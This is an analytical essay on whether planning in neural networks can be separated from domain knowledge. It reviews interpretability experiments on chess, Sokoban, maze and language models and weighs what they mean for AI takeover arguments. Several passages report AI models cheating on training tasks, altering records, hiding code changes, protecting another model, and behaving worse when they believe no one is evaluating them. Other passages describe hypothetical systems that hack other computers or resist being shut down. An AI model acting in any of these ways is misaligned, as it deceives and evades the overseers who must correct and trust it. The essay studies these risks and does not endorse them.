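In a causal intervention, researchers change a network's activations and observe how its output changes. The most common kind is activation patching, in which they run the network on two inputs and copy some activations from the first run into the second. Suppose the network is told to send a truck to Rome in the first run and to London in the second. If patching makes the truck set off for Rome in the second run, the network must have been using the information in the copied activations. Researchers can also set activations to zero (ablation) or add a fixed pattern to them (steering).

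Some researchers accept decodable information as enough evidence of planning. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) count a model as planning a paragraph if its activations contain information about the paragraph before the model writes it. From a small Llama model's activations at a paragraph break, they recovered about as much information about the next paragraph as its first five tokens would provide. Such decoding could be useful for monitoring, but a model that had merely registered the topic of the conversation might pass the same test. Showing that a network uses the decoded information requires an intervention.

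### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its behaviour encodes a model of its world, which an outsider can extract from the agent's choices alone.

The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal made of up to *n* subgoals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The outsider's estimate then satisfies:

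$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here *P* is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and *P̂* is the estimate.

Suppose that snow sometimes blocks the road out of Lyon, so that an attempt to drive to Paris succeeds 80% of the time. The outsider gives the agent the goal of making 100 attempts and either getting through at most 70 times or getting through more than 70 times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these options. A competent agent chooses the second. If the outsider raises the threshold to 90, the agent chooses the first. The outsider can infer that the success rate is about 80% from the threshold at which the agent's choice switches. By the formula, the error is at most 6 percentage points with *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, and less than one with *n* = 10,001.

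An agent that cares only about the next state is an exception, because Richens and colleagues proved that no part of a world model can be extracted from its choices. They also tried the method on a trained agent in a world with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the extracted model still had a low average error. That error shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, and showed that far fewer goals are enough.

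None of this shows that the agent has a planner. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it. A huge table listing the best action for every goal would meet their assumptions, and an outsider could extract a world model from it, even though the table does no planning. The theorem also covers only new goals in one world, and they argue that handling new worlds requires strictly more knowledge. The theorem therefore supports a claim both sides of the dispute can accept, that an agent needs a lot of domain knowledge to pursue many goals in a domain.

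### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search that programmers wrote. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network without this search. The network alone chooses a move in a single pass and is still a very strong player. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change what it has computed about one square without altering the rest.

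In one of the chess puzzles, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. A black pawn has to take it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it moves the knight, although nothing has happened there yet.

Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version failed. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched Leela's activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time, and measured the effect on the log odds of the right move. Patching the square of the third move (counting both players' moves) in a middle layer had an effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the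 first move's square and the square they had altered, had less than a third of this effect.

They also found an attention head, a component that moves information between squares, that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, deleting that one connection, one of about 1.5 million such numbers, cut the right move's probability from 50% to 18% or lower. A probe correctly identified the third move's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters.

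Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela looks ahead along one line of play, but not whether it compares several, which they would call search. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equal solutions. Patching the third-move square of one solution often made Leela more likely to start the other, which suggests that it compares the two. Cruz also found weaker traces of moves up to seven ahead, but couldn't rule out that all of this is sophisticated pattern matching.

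The mechanism is partly general, since the attention head that carries information back from the third move seems to do the same for the fifth and seventh. But it is also tied to chess. That head matters most when the line ends in checkmate, and a different head matters more when it doesn't. Leela also has 78 heads that follow the movements of knights, bishops or rooks, and Jenner and colleagues found that it uses them to work out what a piece could do after a future move. A look-ahead mechanism built from the moves of chess pieces would be little use for planning deliveries.

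Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move Leela plays. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move Leela would have chosen at each layer. It identifies 8,648 hard puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was different. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, but the last layers had shifted towards safer moves. When steered to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of them.

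Some of this recovery may come from more aggressive play, since 87.3% of the 8,648 puzzles require a sacrifice. On a broader set, the same steering also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved. But a separate part of the network, which predicts who will win, rated the right move above Leela's actual choice 97% of the time. The network had apparently done the calculation and then overridden the result. Replacing the goal of a network's look-ahead might therefore change little if later layers override its output.

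### How a Sokoban network builds a plan

Researchers know much more about how a plan forms in a smaller network. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target square. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a written search procedure or a description of the rules. It has about 1.3 million parameters, a hundredth as many as the small language model GPT-2.

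The network stores its activations in channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the grid. In 59 of the 96 channels, the numbers describe future movement. A high number on a square in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will later be pushed right. The network updates its channels with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way everywhere on the board. To plan a route for a box, it does roughly the following:

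1. It marks the first squares of possible paths next to the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. Its kernels extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines and mostly turn when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop a path from running through them.
4. The same kernels carry the negative numbers back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can grow.
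5. Where two paths lead a box in different directions, the stronger signal suppresses the weaker one until only one direction is left.

Suppose a box could reach its target by moving down and then right, or right and then down. At first the network represents both paths with almost equal strength. Within a couple of moves, only the slightly stronger one is still active. When Taufeeque and colleagues deleted the connections through which the directions suppress each other, both paths stayed active and the network couldn't select one.

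Other interventions confirm that the network uses these channels. Erasing what the 59 path channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing it in the other 37 channels cut the share by 10.5%. Changing the channels for the player's movement made the network switch to a chosen action 53% of the time. The same kind of edit guided by an earlier probe worked only 21% of the time, because the probe had also picked up channels that merely tend to be active at the same time.

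The procedure works outside the conditions of training. The network trained only on ten-by-ten boards, but it solved a forty-by-forty board after the researchers strengthened its path-extending kernels by a factor of 1.4. It also benefits from extra time to compute. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a talk on the same work, that it often gains this time by pacing in circles before its first push.

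Taufeeque and colleagues consider the network a working example of the inner optimiser that Hubinger and colleagues predicted. It builds competing plans and selects between them, and its activations explicitly represent its targets. But its tendency to choose short routes isn't represented anywhere. Although training penalised every step, the path channels contain no measure of length. The network usually selects short paths because they connect a box to its target first.

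The Sokoban network's planning mechanism is separable from domain knowledge in a much weaker sense than a classical planner is. It handles any arrangement of boxes and targets, so it can plan for many goals within Sokoban. But the same kernels contain the rules of pushing and carry out the search. In MuZero, by contrast, programmers wrote the search separately from the learned rules. If the rules of Sokoban changed so that boxes could be pulled, an engineer would have to change the network's planner itself, because it has no separate domain file to replace.

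### Planning a few words ahead

A language model writes one token at a time, but some text requires it to prepare for a later word. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". As Hanna and Ameisen recount, the researchers found that the model had an internal representation of "rabbit" before it reached the end of the line. When the researchers changed that representation, the last word and the words leading up to it also changed.

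Hanna and Ameisen use this result to define latent planning. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular later word or idea (forward planning) and must shape the words leading up to it so that it fits (backward planning). They looked for both in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, by training auxiliary networks to break the activations into features that each stand for one idea.

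In the simplest task, the models had to complete a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so a model must represent "accountant" before it can choose "an" over the more common "a". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases where "an" was correct. Suppressing the features for the planned word made the models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening those features fivefold made the models much better at it.

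The models planned much less in rhyming couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, mostly by looking back at the end of the first line once the second was nearly finished. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for the rhyme with those for another sound, the model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This was forward planning, but there was little sign of backward planning, because the words before the new rhyme didn't lead up to it any better than the original words did.

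Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models have "piecemeal planning abilities" rather than a single planning mechanism. They think a model first learns to plan where planning is common and useful in its training text, which would explain why it can plan for "an" but not for a couplet. The models are small, though, and they suggest that reinforcement learning might create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier words.

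Size alone doesn't produce the mechanism. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested rhyming couplets in Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters. In larger models, their probes were better at reading the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, before the second line began. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in 63% of Gemma-3-27B's completions but had almost no effect in any other model, including the larger Llama-3.1-70B. The other models instead took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line.

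The figure for Gemma comes from only five pairs of couplets and could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%, but the contrast with the other models is clear. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads. Probes alone would have shown apparent plans at the line break in the largest model of each family, but only one of those models used them.

Agents show a similar gap between what a probe can read and what the model does. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, tested two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B on navigating a small grid and shopping in a simulated online store. They trained probes to read which action would lead to the best results. In 34% to 58% of grid situations, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The model chose the best move when the probe missed it in less than 2%. In the store,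 the figures were about 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%.

The probes had learned from correct answers, so they may have combined information that the models never put together. Steering provides a partial check. Pushing the activations in the direction the probes used had little consistent effect on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues then steered in a direction based on how activations naturally differ between better and worse actions. This worked more reliably and raised the larger Qwen model's average score in the store from 0.358 to 0.452, so the models contained some useful information about consequences that they normally failed to act on. A model that plans badly may still have evaluated its options quite well, much as Leela sometimes finds a checkmate but plays another move.

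### Replacing the goal

Most of these interventions changed a plan or damaged the mechanism that produces it. Retargeting a network requires changing its goal and letting the network compute a plan to reach the new one.

The best-known attempt to give a trained network another goal used one that moves a mouse through mazes. In training, the mouse was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right corner, so the network learned to head for both the cheese and that corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found eleven channels that track where the cheese is. They could send the mouse towards other squares by editing these channels, but with only partial control.

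They also ran the network on one maze with and without the cheese, and subtracted the difference in activations while the mouse was moving. The mouse then ignored the cheese. Subtracting the same difference worked in a different maze as long as the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, so the effect seems to depend on the location of the cheese and not on the walls. Another activation pattern, made by opening a path to the extreme top right corner, strengthened the mouse's attraction to that corner and often worked in other mazes too.

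Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing an editable goal. The network has some representation of where to go that is separate from its knowledge of the walls, and changing that representation redirects otherwise competent behaviour. But both goals came from training, the new destinations were squares in the same kind of maze, and even in those mazes the changes only partly controlled where the network went.

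*ManipScope* (2026) reports a later, less successful attempt with a robot-control model. Researchers replaced the model's internal representation of the near future with one from a run that had a different target. This changed the commands to the robot's joints by about 1.7 degrees on average, but many edits can change what a network does without redirecting it to a new goal. If the model had adopted the new goal, the changed commands should have brought the robot closer to the new target relative to the old one. They did so by an average of 0.56 millimetres, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 1.30, so there may have been no real effect. The paper treats the experiment as exploratory and concludes that it does not establish useful goal transfer.

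By that standard, switching the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B is a small success. Given a different rhyme sound as its goal, the model writes a new line that ends in that sound. But the line is only about eight words long, and a model can often rhyme without planning ahead.

### What one mechanism for several domains would look like

Each of these mechanisms works within one domain or over a few words. Wentworth's claim requires a single process that produces plans in many domains. The same language model would have to be tested in at least two, such as delivering packages and scheduling operations in a hospital. A convincing experiment would have four parts:

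1. In the delivery tasks, researchers find the activations that hold the goal, by patching in activations from runs with a different destination.
2. They check that the model makes a new plan for the new goal. The situation should be one in which the plan from the other run would fail. If the package is now bound for Rome and the usual road there is closed, for example, the model should find another way. Otherwise the patch may have copied a finished plan along with the goal.
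3. They use the same components to change the goal in the hospital tasks, without searching for new ones.
4. They disable the process that turns the goal into a plan. Planning should get much worse in both domains, while the model can still answer factual questions about them and say what each action does. Disabling a similar number of random components should do much less harm.

Success in the third part wouldn't be enough to show that a model has a general planner. The model might keep the user's request in one place and pass it to separate machinery for each domain, like the "big switch" that some researchers once imagined. Its goal would then be easy to replace, even without a general planner. The fourth part tests for this, because disabling the machinery for deliveries in such a model should leave hospital planning intact.

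An intermediate result is also possible. If general planning consists of learned habits, disabling a component used for deliveries should harm performance in other domains only to the extent that they need the same steps.

Reasoning models make this kind of experiment harder. They do much of their planning in written text, so the mechanism may be a loop that runs over thousands of forward passes rather than a structure within any one of them. A model with an edited goal might revert to the old one because it is still in the text the model has written. Researchers would have to maintain the edit for the whole answer or change the text as well. They would also need access to the model's activations, which the developers of the strongest planners, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, don't release. The largest model in any of the open experiments on language was Llama-3.1-70B.

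## What arguments about AI risk need from a general planner

Many arguments about AI risk would still hold if no network contained a single planning mechanism. They depend more on how much of its knowledge a system can use when it pursues a goal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is unusually explicit about this requirement.

### The step where planning has to reach across domains

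Carlsmith focuses on systems with three properties. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if those models are broad and accurate enough to represent what it would gain from power over people and its surroundings.

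The argument has six premises, and Carlsmith gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build systems with all three properties | 65% | Planning that uses broad knowledge |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | How useful such planning is |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% | Control over goals |
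| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Goals, opportunities and which plans a system considers |
| Their power grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | Capability compared with human defences |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | A judgement about value |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

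The first premise requires general planning. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plans well but has no strategic awareness, because its models cover only the Go board. A language model may have been trained on a great deal of text about money, politics and computer security, but Carlsmith wouldn't count it as strategically aware either unless it used that knowledge in making plans. Having both broad knowledge and an ability to plan isn't enough if the system doesn't use the knowledge when it plans.

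Carlsmith requires only that a system be enough like a planner that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as one. The system doesn't need a separate planning module and may consist of many parts that don't plan. Wentworth's retargetable search would qualify, and so would the collection of habits that Gillen described, as long as it could fetch useful knowledge from any domain.

Carlsmith gives the example of a system that runs an electrical grid and has a faulty goal, so that in certain storms it sends electricity only to town A. If its planning covers only switches and cables, it leaves town B in the dark and does nothing worse. If its planning covers everything it knows, it might also hack into other computers to improve its calculations, or resist engineers who try to take it offline.

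A system might also know about hacking but never consider it as an option. Carlsmith calls such planning "pruned" and thinks training might produce it, though this would be "a delicate dance". Most people rarely consider murder as a way to get what they want, which may be some evidence that planning can be pruned. But murder would seldom serve their goals anyway, and Carlsmith expects people to consider it more often when it would. The research model MacDermott imagines, which has broad knowledge but plans narrowly, would be pruned in this sense.

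### Where goals and dispositions come in

A general planner can work towards any goal and need not have one of its own, so Carlsmith needs separate reasons to expect bad goals. First, developers often reward something that only roughly matches what they want. In one experiment, an AI that earned rewards for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Second, training selects systems for how well they perform and doesn't directly control what they aim for. Hubinger, for example, imagines a network that looks for red things instead of doors. Both problems can affect a system with very narrow planning.

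Whether a system acts on a bad goal also depends on its circumstances. Carlsmith observes that most people don't try to found a billion-dollar company, because the likely return on the effort is too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A system that never seeks power while it is weak may therefore have the same goals as one that seeks it when the opportunity is better.

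Some behaviour that looks like power-seeking requires little generality. When OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, the agents learned to take control of blocks and ramps without being directly rewarded for it. The hiders locked away ramps that only the seekers could use. It is unclear how much these agents planned, and repeated play in one environment may have been enough to teach them this behaviour. Carlsmith, by contrast, worries that a system with strategic awareness could see the value of resources in situations where it had never practised taking them.

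### Yudkowsky's claim about search

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the details of a planner matter much less than whether it works. He sees danger in any process that searches effectively for ways to bring about a difficult outcome. Suppose the outcome is that every package in Europe arrives on time for ten years. Plans that achieve this are likely to involve acquiring money, trucks and influence, and stopping anyone from shutting the system down. An effective search will tend to find such plans, whether it compares millions of possibilities or relies on a few very general habits. In a 2021 debate with Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky extended this point to systems that only write plans for people to carry out, because the dangerous steps would be in the plan itself.

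Yudkowsky also suspects that strong optimisation tends to produce planners. His example, which Carlsmith cites, is natural selection, which has no foresight but optimised so hard for reproduction that it eventually produced humans. The related safety advice is to build systems that never search for ways to kill people, rather than rely on the search finding none.

If Yudkowsky is right, the danger depends little on whether researchers find one planning mechanism or many, but it does depend on the range of options a system searches. Stockfish searches chess positions far more effectively than any person and is harmless because all its options are moves on a board. A person told to win a chess match by any means might secretly consult Stockfish or bribe the opponent. Yudkowsky's claim applies to searches that include options like these. He expects difficult real-world work to require such searches,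 while Hanson and Drexler expect large collections of narrower systems to do much of that work.

### Whether capable planners have one lasting goal

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes the usual argument for expecting AI to seek power. The argument is that gaining power helps with many training tasks, so a model learns to seek power and then does so in the real world too. He objects that this depends on a hidden assumption that the model focuses on "a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursues it in a clean, calculating way.

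According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more complicated than a general planner. Models pick up many humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the human writing they first train on, and later training mostly selects among these. Training can also teach a model how to do a task, so that it doesn't have to work out a method from the goal alone. This idea is close to the "shaped cognition" that others in the debate describe.

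Amodei still takes the risk seriously. He expects some of the strange behaviours that models develop to be persistent and destructive, especially as longer tasks require more coherence. A model might even seek power because it had adopted the personality of a fictional villain, without working out that power would be useful. It would still need to plan competently to do much harm.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* makes a more precise objection. It expresses doubt that ordinary training will give AI systems preferences that stay the same in every context and concern the world after the training task ends. The essay grants that future systems will have goals in a useful sense and will plan flexibly. If a rat has learned to walk three steps and press a lever, and the lever is now six steps away, we expect the rat to walk six steps rather than take three and paw at the air. The essay predicts that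 AI systems will adapt in the same way.

Part of the dispute comes down to the order of two logical operators:

$$\text{many goals: } \forall e\; \exists o\; P(e, o) \qquad\qquad \text{one goal: } \exists o\; \forall e\; P(e, o)$$

Here *P*(*e*, *o*) means that the system pursues outcome *o* during task *e*. "Many goals" means that the system pursues some outcome in each task, such as delivering packages on Monday and scheduling operations on Tuesday, while "one goal" means that it pursues the same outcome in every task. According to the essay, arguments from the usefulness of planning support only "many goals", but common accounts of AI takeover require "one goal". A fully retargetable planner fits "many goals", so finding such a planner inside a network would not be evidence of a lasting hidden goal.

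The essay examines two such accounts. In Evan Hubinger's, a model with a hidden long-term goal behaves well in training so it can pursue that goal later. Supporters point out that a huge number of hidden goals would lead to good behaviour in training, while very few goals are the ones developers intended. The essay answers with a parody by Quintin Pope, in which an image generator secretly draws a llama and erases it before producing the requested picture. The generator could draw countless different llamas, but their number is no reason to expect that it draws any. In Ajeya Cotra's account, a model comes to value reward itself and takes over to control its supply. The essay replies that reward is defined only within training, so the model would first have to invent a version that applied outside it.

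### Answers to the doubts about lasting goals

One reader of *Two Tales* answered that a goal doesn't have to last through training to be dangerous. A typo in otherwise harmless instructions might make one copy of a model want as many paperclips as possible. That copy could hack into other computers and start more copies with the same instructions. Or a system that cares only about its current task might build a second system to help, and the second might take over before the task ends. In both cases, the goal comes from an accident or an ordinary task, and the harm comes from planning that reaches far beyond the assigned domain. These cases don't show that training produces stable goals, but they make the absence of such goals less reassuring.

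A comment on *On the Adolescence of Technology* defends the assumption that Amodei criticised, calling it "a carefully argued conclusion". According to the comment, even a system with complicated preferences could behave as if it had one obsession, because a system that gets diminishing returns from everything it values will eventually spend nearly all its resources on whichever preference is slowest to satisfy.

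For example, a system might have 1,000 units of resources and two goals. Using *x* units on goal A leaves a shortfall of 1/2^*x*, and using *y* units on goal B leaves a shortfall of 1/(1 + *y*). To minimize the total shortfall, the system should use about 19 units on A and 981 on B. With a million units, it should still use only about 39 on A.

This reasoning applies to a system that has fixed preferences and maximises their total satisfaction, and Amodei doubts that AI systems fit that description. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* notes that an observer can always find some set of preferences that fits a system's behaviour. That doesn't mean the system contains those preferences or will follow them to extremes. The essay also distinguishes having some reason to do something from having sufficient reason. Anyone who wants money has some reason to rob a poorly guarded bank, but most people have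 stronger reasons not to.

### Models that broke rules during tasks

So far, the evidence from real systems points more to excessive persistence on assigned tasks than to lasting hidden goals. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model that April. Anthropic did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals", but had seen that it was willing to take misaligned actions to complete tasks.

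Amodei describes an experiment in which researchers told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks, but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. According to Amodei, Claude cheated, decided that it must be a "bad person", and began to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved this by instead asking Claude to cheat whenever it can, because this helps the researchers understand the environments. Claude can then cheat without seeing itself as bad.

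The cheating suggests that a system may break a rule even when its task is harmless. It is weak evidence that the model could plan across distant domains, because exploiting a flaw in a training environment requires planning only within that environment. If Amodei's explanation is right, the bad behaviour spread because the model's self-image changed, rather than because a plan required it. A disposition may therefore spread to new domains even if planning ability does not, and it would be more dangerous in a system that could consider more options when planning.

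Anthropic describes case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human proxy. It uses "agentic misalignment" for cases where a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. Such cases are closer to what Carlsmith fears, although a motivation that appears in one situation may not appear in the next.

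### What the positions imply in practice

The main positions on separability lead to different expectations about four practical questions:

| Question | One general planner | Mostly domain knowledge | Planning assembled from habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a knowledgeable system become dangerous suddenly? | Yes, if it gains a good planner | Unlikely, because each domain takes separate work | Possibly, if existing habits begin to combine |
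| Does withholding dangerous knowledge protect people? | Until the system can find or derive it | Yes, to a large extent | Partly, depending on its research habits |
| Do tests in one domain predict ability in another? | Yes, where it has the relevant knowledge | Very little | Where the domains share steps |
| Can developers build knowledge without agency? | Yes, by leaving out the planner | Mostly, by building specialists | Harder, because training may mix the two |

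### A planning overhang

People once expected AI agents to start out weak in both knowledge and planning, which would give the world time to notice and correct bad behaviour. Language models instead learned an enormous amount before they became capable agents. Some worry about a "planning overhang", in which good forecasting and planning tools with no goals of their own accumulate until somebody builds an agent that can use them. That agent would be far more capable than it could have been alone. Improving such tools to human level could also help the agent more than it helped people, who can already plan that well.

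Some evidence suggests that small additions can let a model use much more of the ability it already has. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning. Luo and colleagues found that models contained useful information about the consequences of actions but often failed to act on it.

Other results suggest limits. Extra search helped MuZero only slightly in unfamiliar situations. The language models that controlled a humanoid robot could presumably describe how to load a dishwasher, but they couldn't put the dishes in the rack. A planner needs knowledge that lets it predict the results of its actions, and training on text about an activity doesn't always provide that.

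For years, developers have also been adding tools, memory and training for long tasks, so they have already used some of the overhang. A sudden change now would probably happen only if planning drew on knowledge that models had but rarely used. Safety evaluations done before such a change could quickly become out of date.

### Withholding dangerous knowledge

A general planner would treat missing knowledge as one more subgoal, much as the General Problem Solver treated a missing plane ticket. It might search the internet, run an experiment or ask someone. Carlsmith adds that a system may infer strategically important facts from apparently harmless ones, and that training a system on huge amounts of internet text makes it hard to limit what it understands about its own situation. When Moonshot tried to remove hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model became worse at hacking but remained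 much better at it than its predecessor.

Restricting a system's access can help where removing knowledge doesn't. A system with no internet connection can't look up what its developers left out, and a factory robot may have no way to affect anything outside the factory. But how well these controls work also depends on what the system can do. Carlsmith compares this to hiring a contractor without giving him access to the company's bank account. Withholding access offers little protection if he is secretly an excellent hacker.

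Withholding knowledge can still protect against human misuse. Amodei points out that the people who could make a biological weapon are usually highly trained, with promising careers and much to lose, while those who would want to make one rarely can. A model that guides anyone through the process would give that ability to people with less reason for restraint. Removing the necessary details from the model would make it less helpful to them, even if a very capable planner could eventually recover those details.

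### What tests can predict

A test may measure what a system can do or what it tends to do, and one may carry over to new domains more than the other. The small model that Belcamino and colleagues trained planned well only in familiar domains, so a strong score on deliveries would not have predicted how well it planned elsewhere. With a more general planner, the same score would be better evidence of what the system could do in other domains it understood.

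Good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use, even within one domain. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it believe nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass tests in every domain and still behave badly in use.

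Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers three threats, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report. The company's April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview had relied partly on the model's limited abilities, because Anthropic did not believe the model was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence.

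A safety assessment that relies on a model's limited capabilities holds only while those limits last. If weak general planning is the main limit, a single improvement in planning could make models more dangerous in many domains at once, and evaluators would have to repeat all their tests. If missing domain knowledge is the main limit, evaluators can watch each dangerous domain separately and may get more warning. Whether planning is separable from domain competence therefore affects when a safety assessment no longer holds.

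### Services instead of agents

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from a large collection of services, each doing a particular kind of task with limited time and resources. Some services would help develop new ones, so the collection could keep improving without a single agent in charge. Planning could be a service too, with one system proposing plans, others criticising them, and people deciding which to carry out.

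Specialised systems have clear safety advantages. Carlsmith notes that a system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, could be just as useful for curing cancer as a general system and much less dangerous. But a manufacturer that changes its product may prefer a flexible robot to a new set of specialised ones. For tasks with little training data, such as designing a railway system, it may be most efficient to train a general system first and specialise it later.

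A collection of services can also behave like an agent. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with several systems. One generates plans, one predicts each plan's effect on earnings, one predicts whether a panel of people would consider it legal and ethical, and one divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of them has the goal of raising the company's earnings, but together they plan towards it. People could check the plan at several points. Carlsmith expects competition to create pressure to remove these checks as they become the slowest part of the process, but Drexler disagrees.

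### Dividing an agent into parts

Agency can be divided into goals, knowledge of the situation, planning and the ability to act. Someone making tea needs to want tea, know where the kettle is, work out the steps and be able to carry them out. Organisations often split these parts among several people. A company can supply the goal and the staff, for example, while management consultants study its situation and propose a plan. An AI model could similarly plan for other people's goals without having any of its own.

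Classical planners show that planning can be separated from goals, since the goal is specified in a separate input file. It is less clear whether training can separate them as cleanly in a neural network. A planning system that learns from the results of its plans might acquire aims that bias its advice. Planning also depends on gathering information, because a good plan often includes finding out more about the situation. A planner that can't ask for information will be safer in some ways but worse at planning.

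### Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a design that leaves out goals and action, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for the available data. Another would answer questions by averaging over the theories:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{data}) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid \text{data})\; P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, T)$$

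The system weights each theory *T* by its probability given the data. Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system for scientific research and as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action when the estimated chance of harm is too high. Suppose one theory has a probability of 90% and implies a 0.1% chance of a serious accident on a new delivery route, while another has a probability of 10% and implies a 50% chance. The weighted average is about 5.1%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the route, even though the more probable theory implies that it is safe.

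A user could turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal and carrying out the answer, so the design needs controls on how people use it. Planning might also develop inside the system. Carlsmith argues that a sophisticated predictor might benefit from planning what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue. Such planning could be limited to improving the system's answers, but developers would have to check that it had no other aim.

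### When people supply the planning

An AI without agency could still contribute to a catastrophe if people did the planning. In the best-known version of the paperclip story, a superintelligent agent decides to turn everything, including people, into paperclips. In another version, the system carries out tasks superbly but has no strategic awareness. A person who wants power makes the overall plan, guides the system through important decisions and hides its work from the authorities. The computer worm Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, worked somewhat like this. People spent years planning the attack, and the worm did sophisticated damage without any agency of its own. A catastrophe of this kind might come sooner than the one Carlsmith describes, because the AI would need only advanced capability.

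Even if a person and an AI together have all three of Carlsmith's properties, it matters which of them does the planning. Laws and access controls can restrain people, and their communication with the system may leave evidence for investigators. One person can also direct only a limited number of systems at once. A general-purpose planner would weaken that limit, because the person would have to supply little more than the goal.
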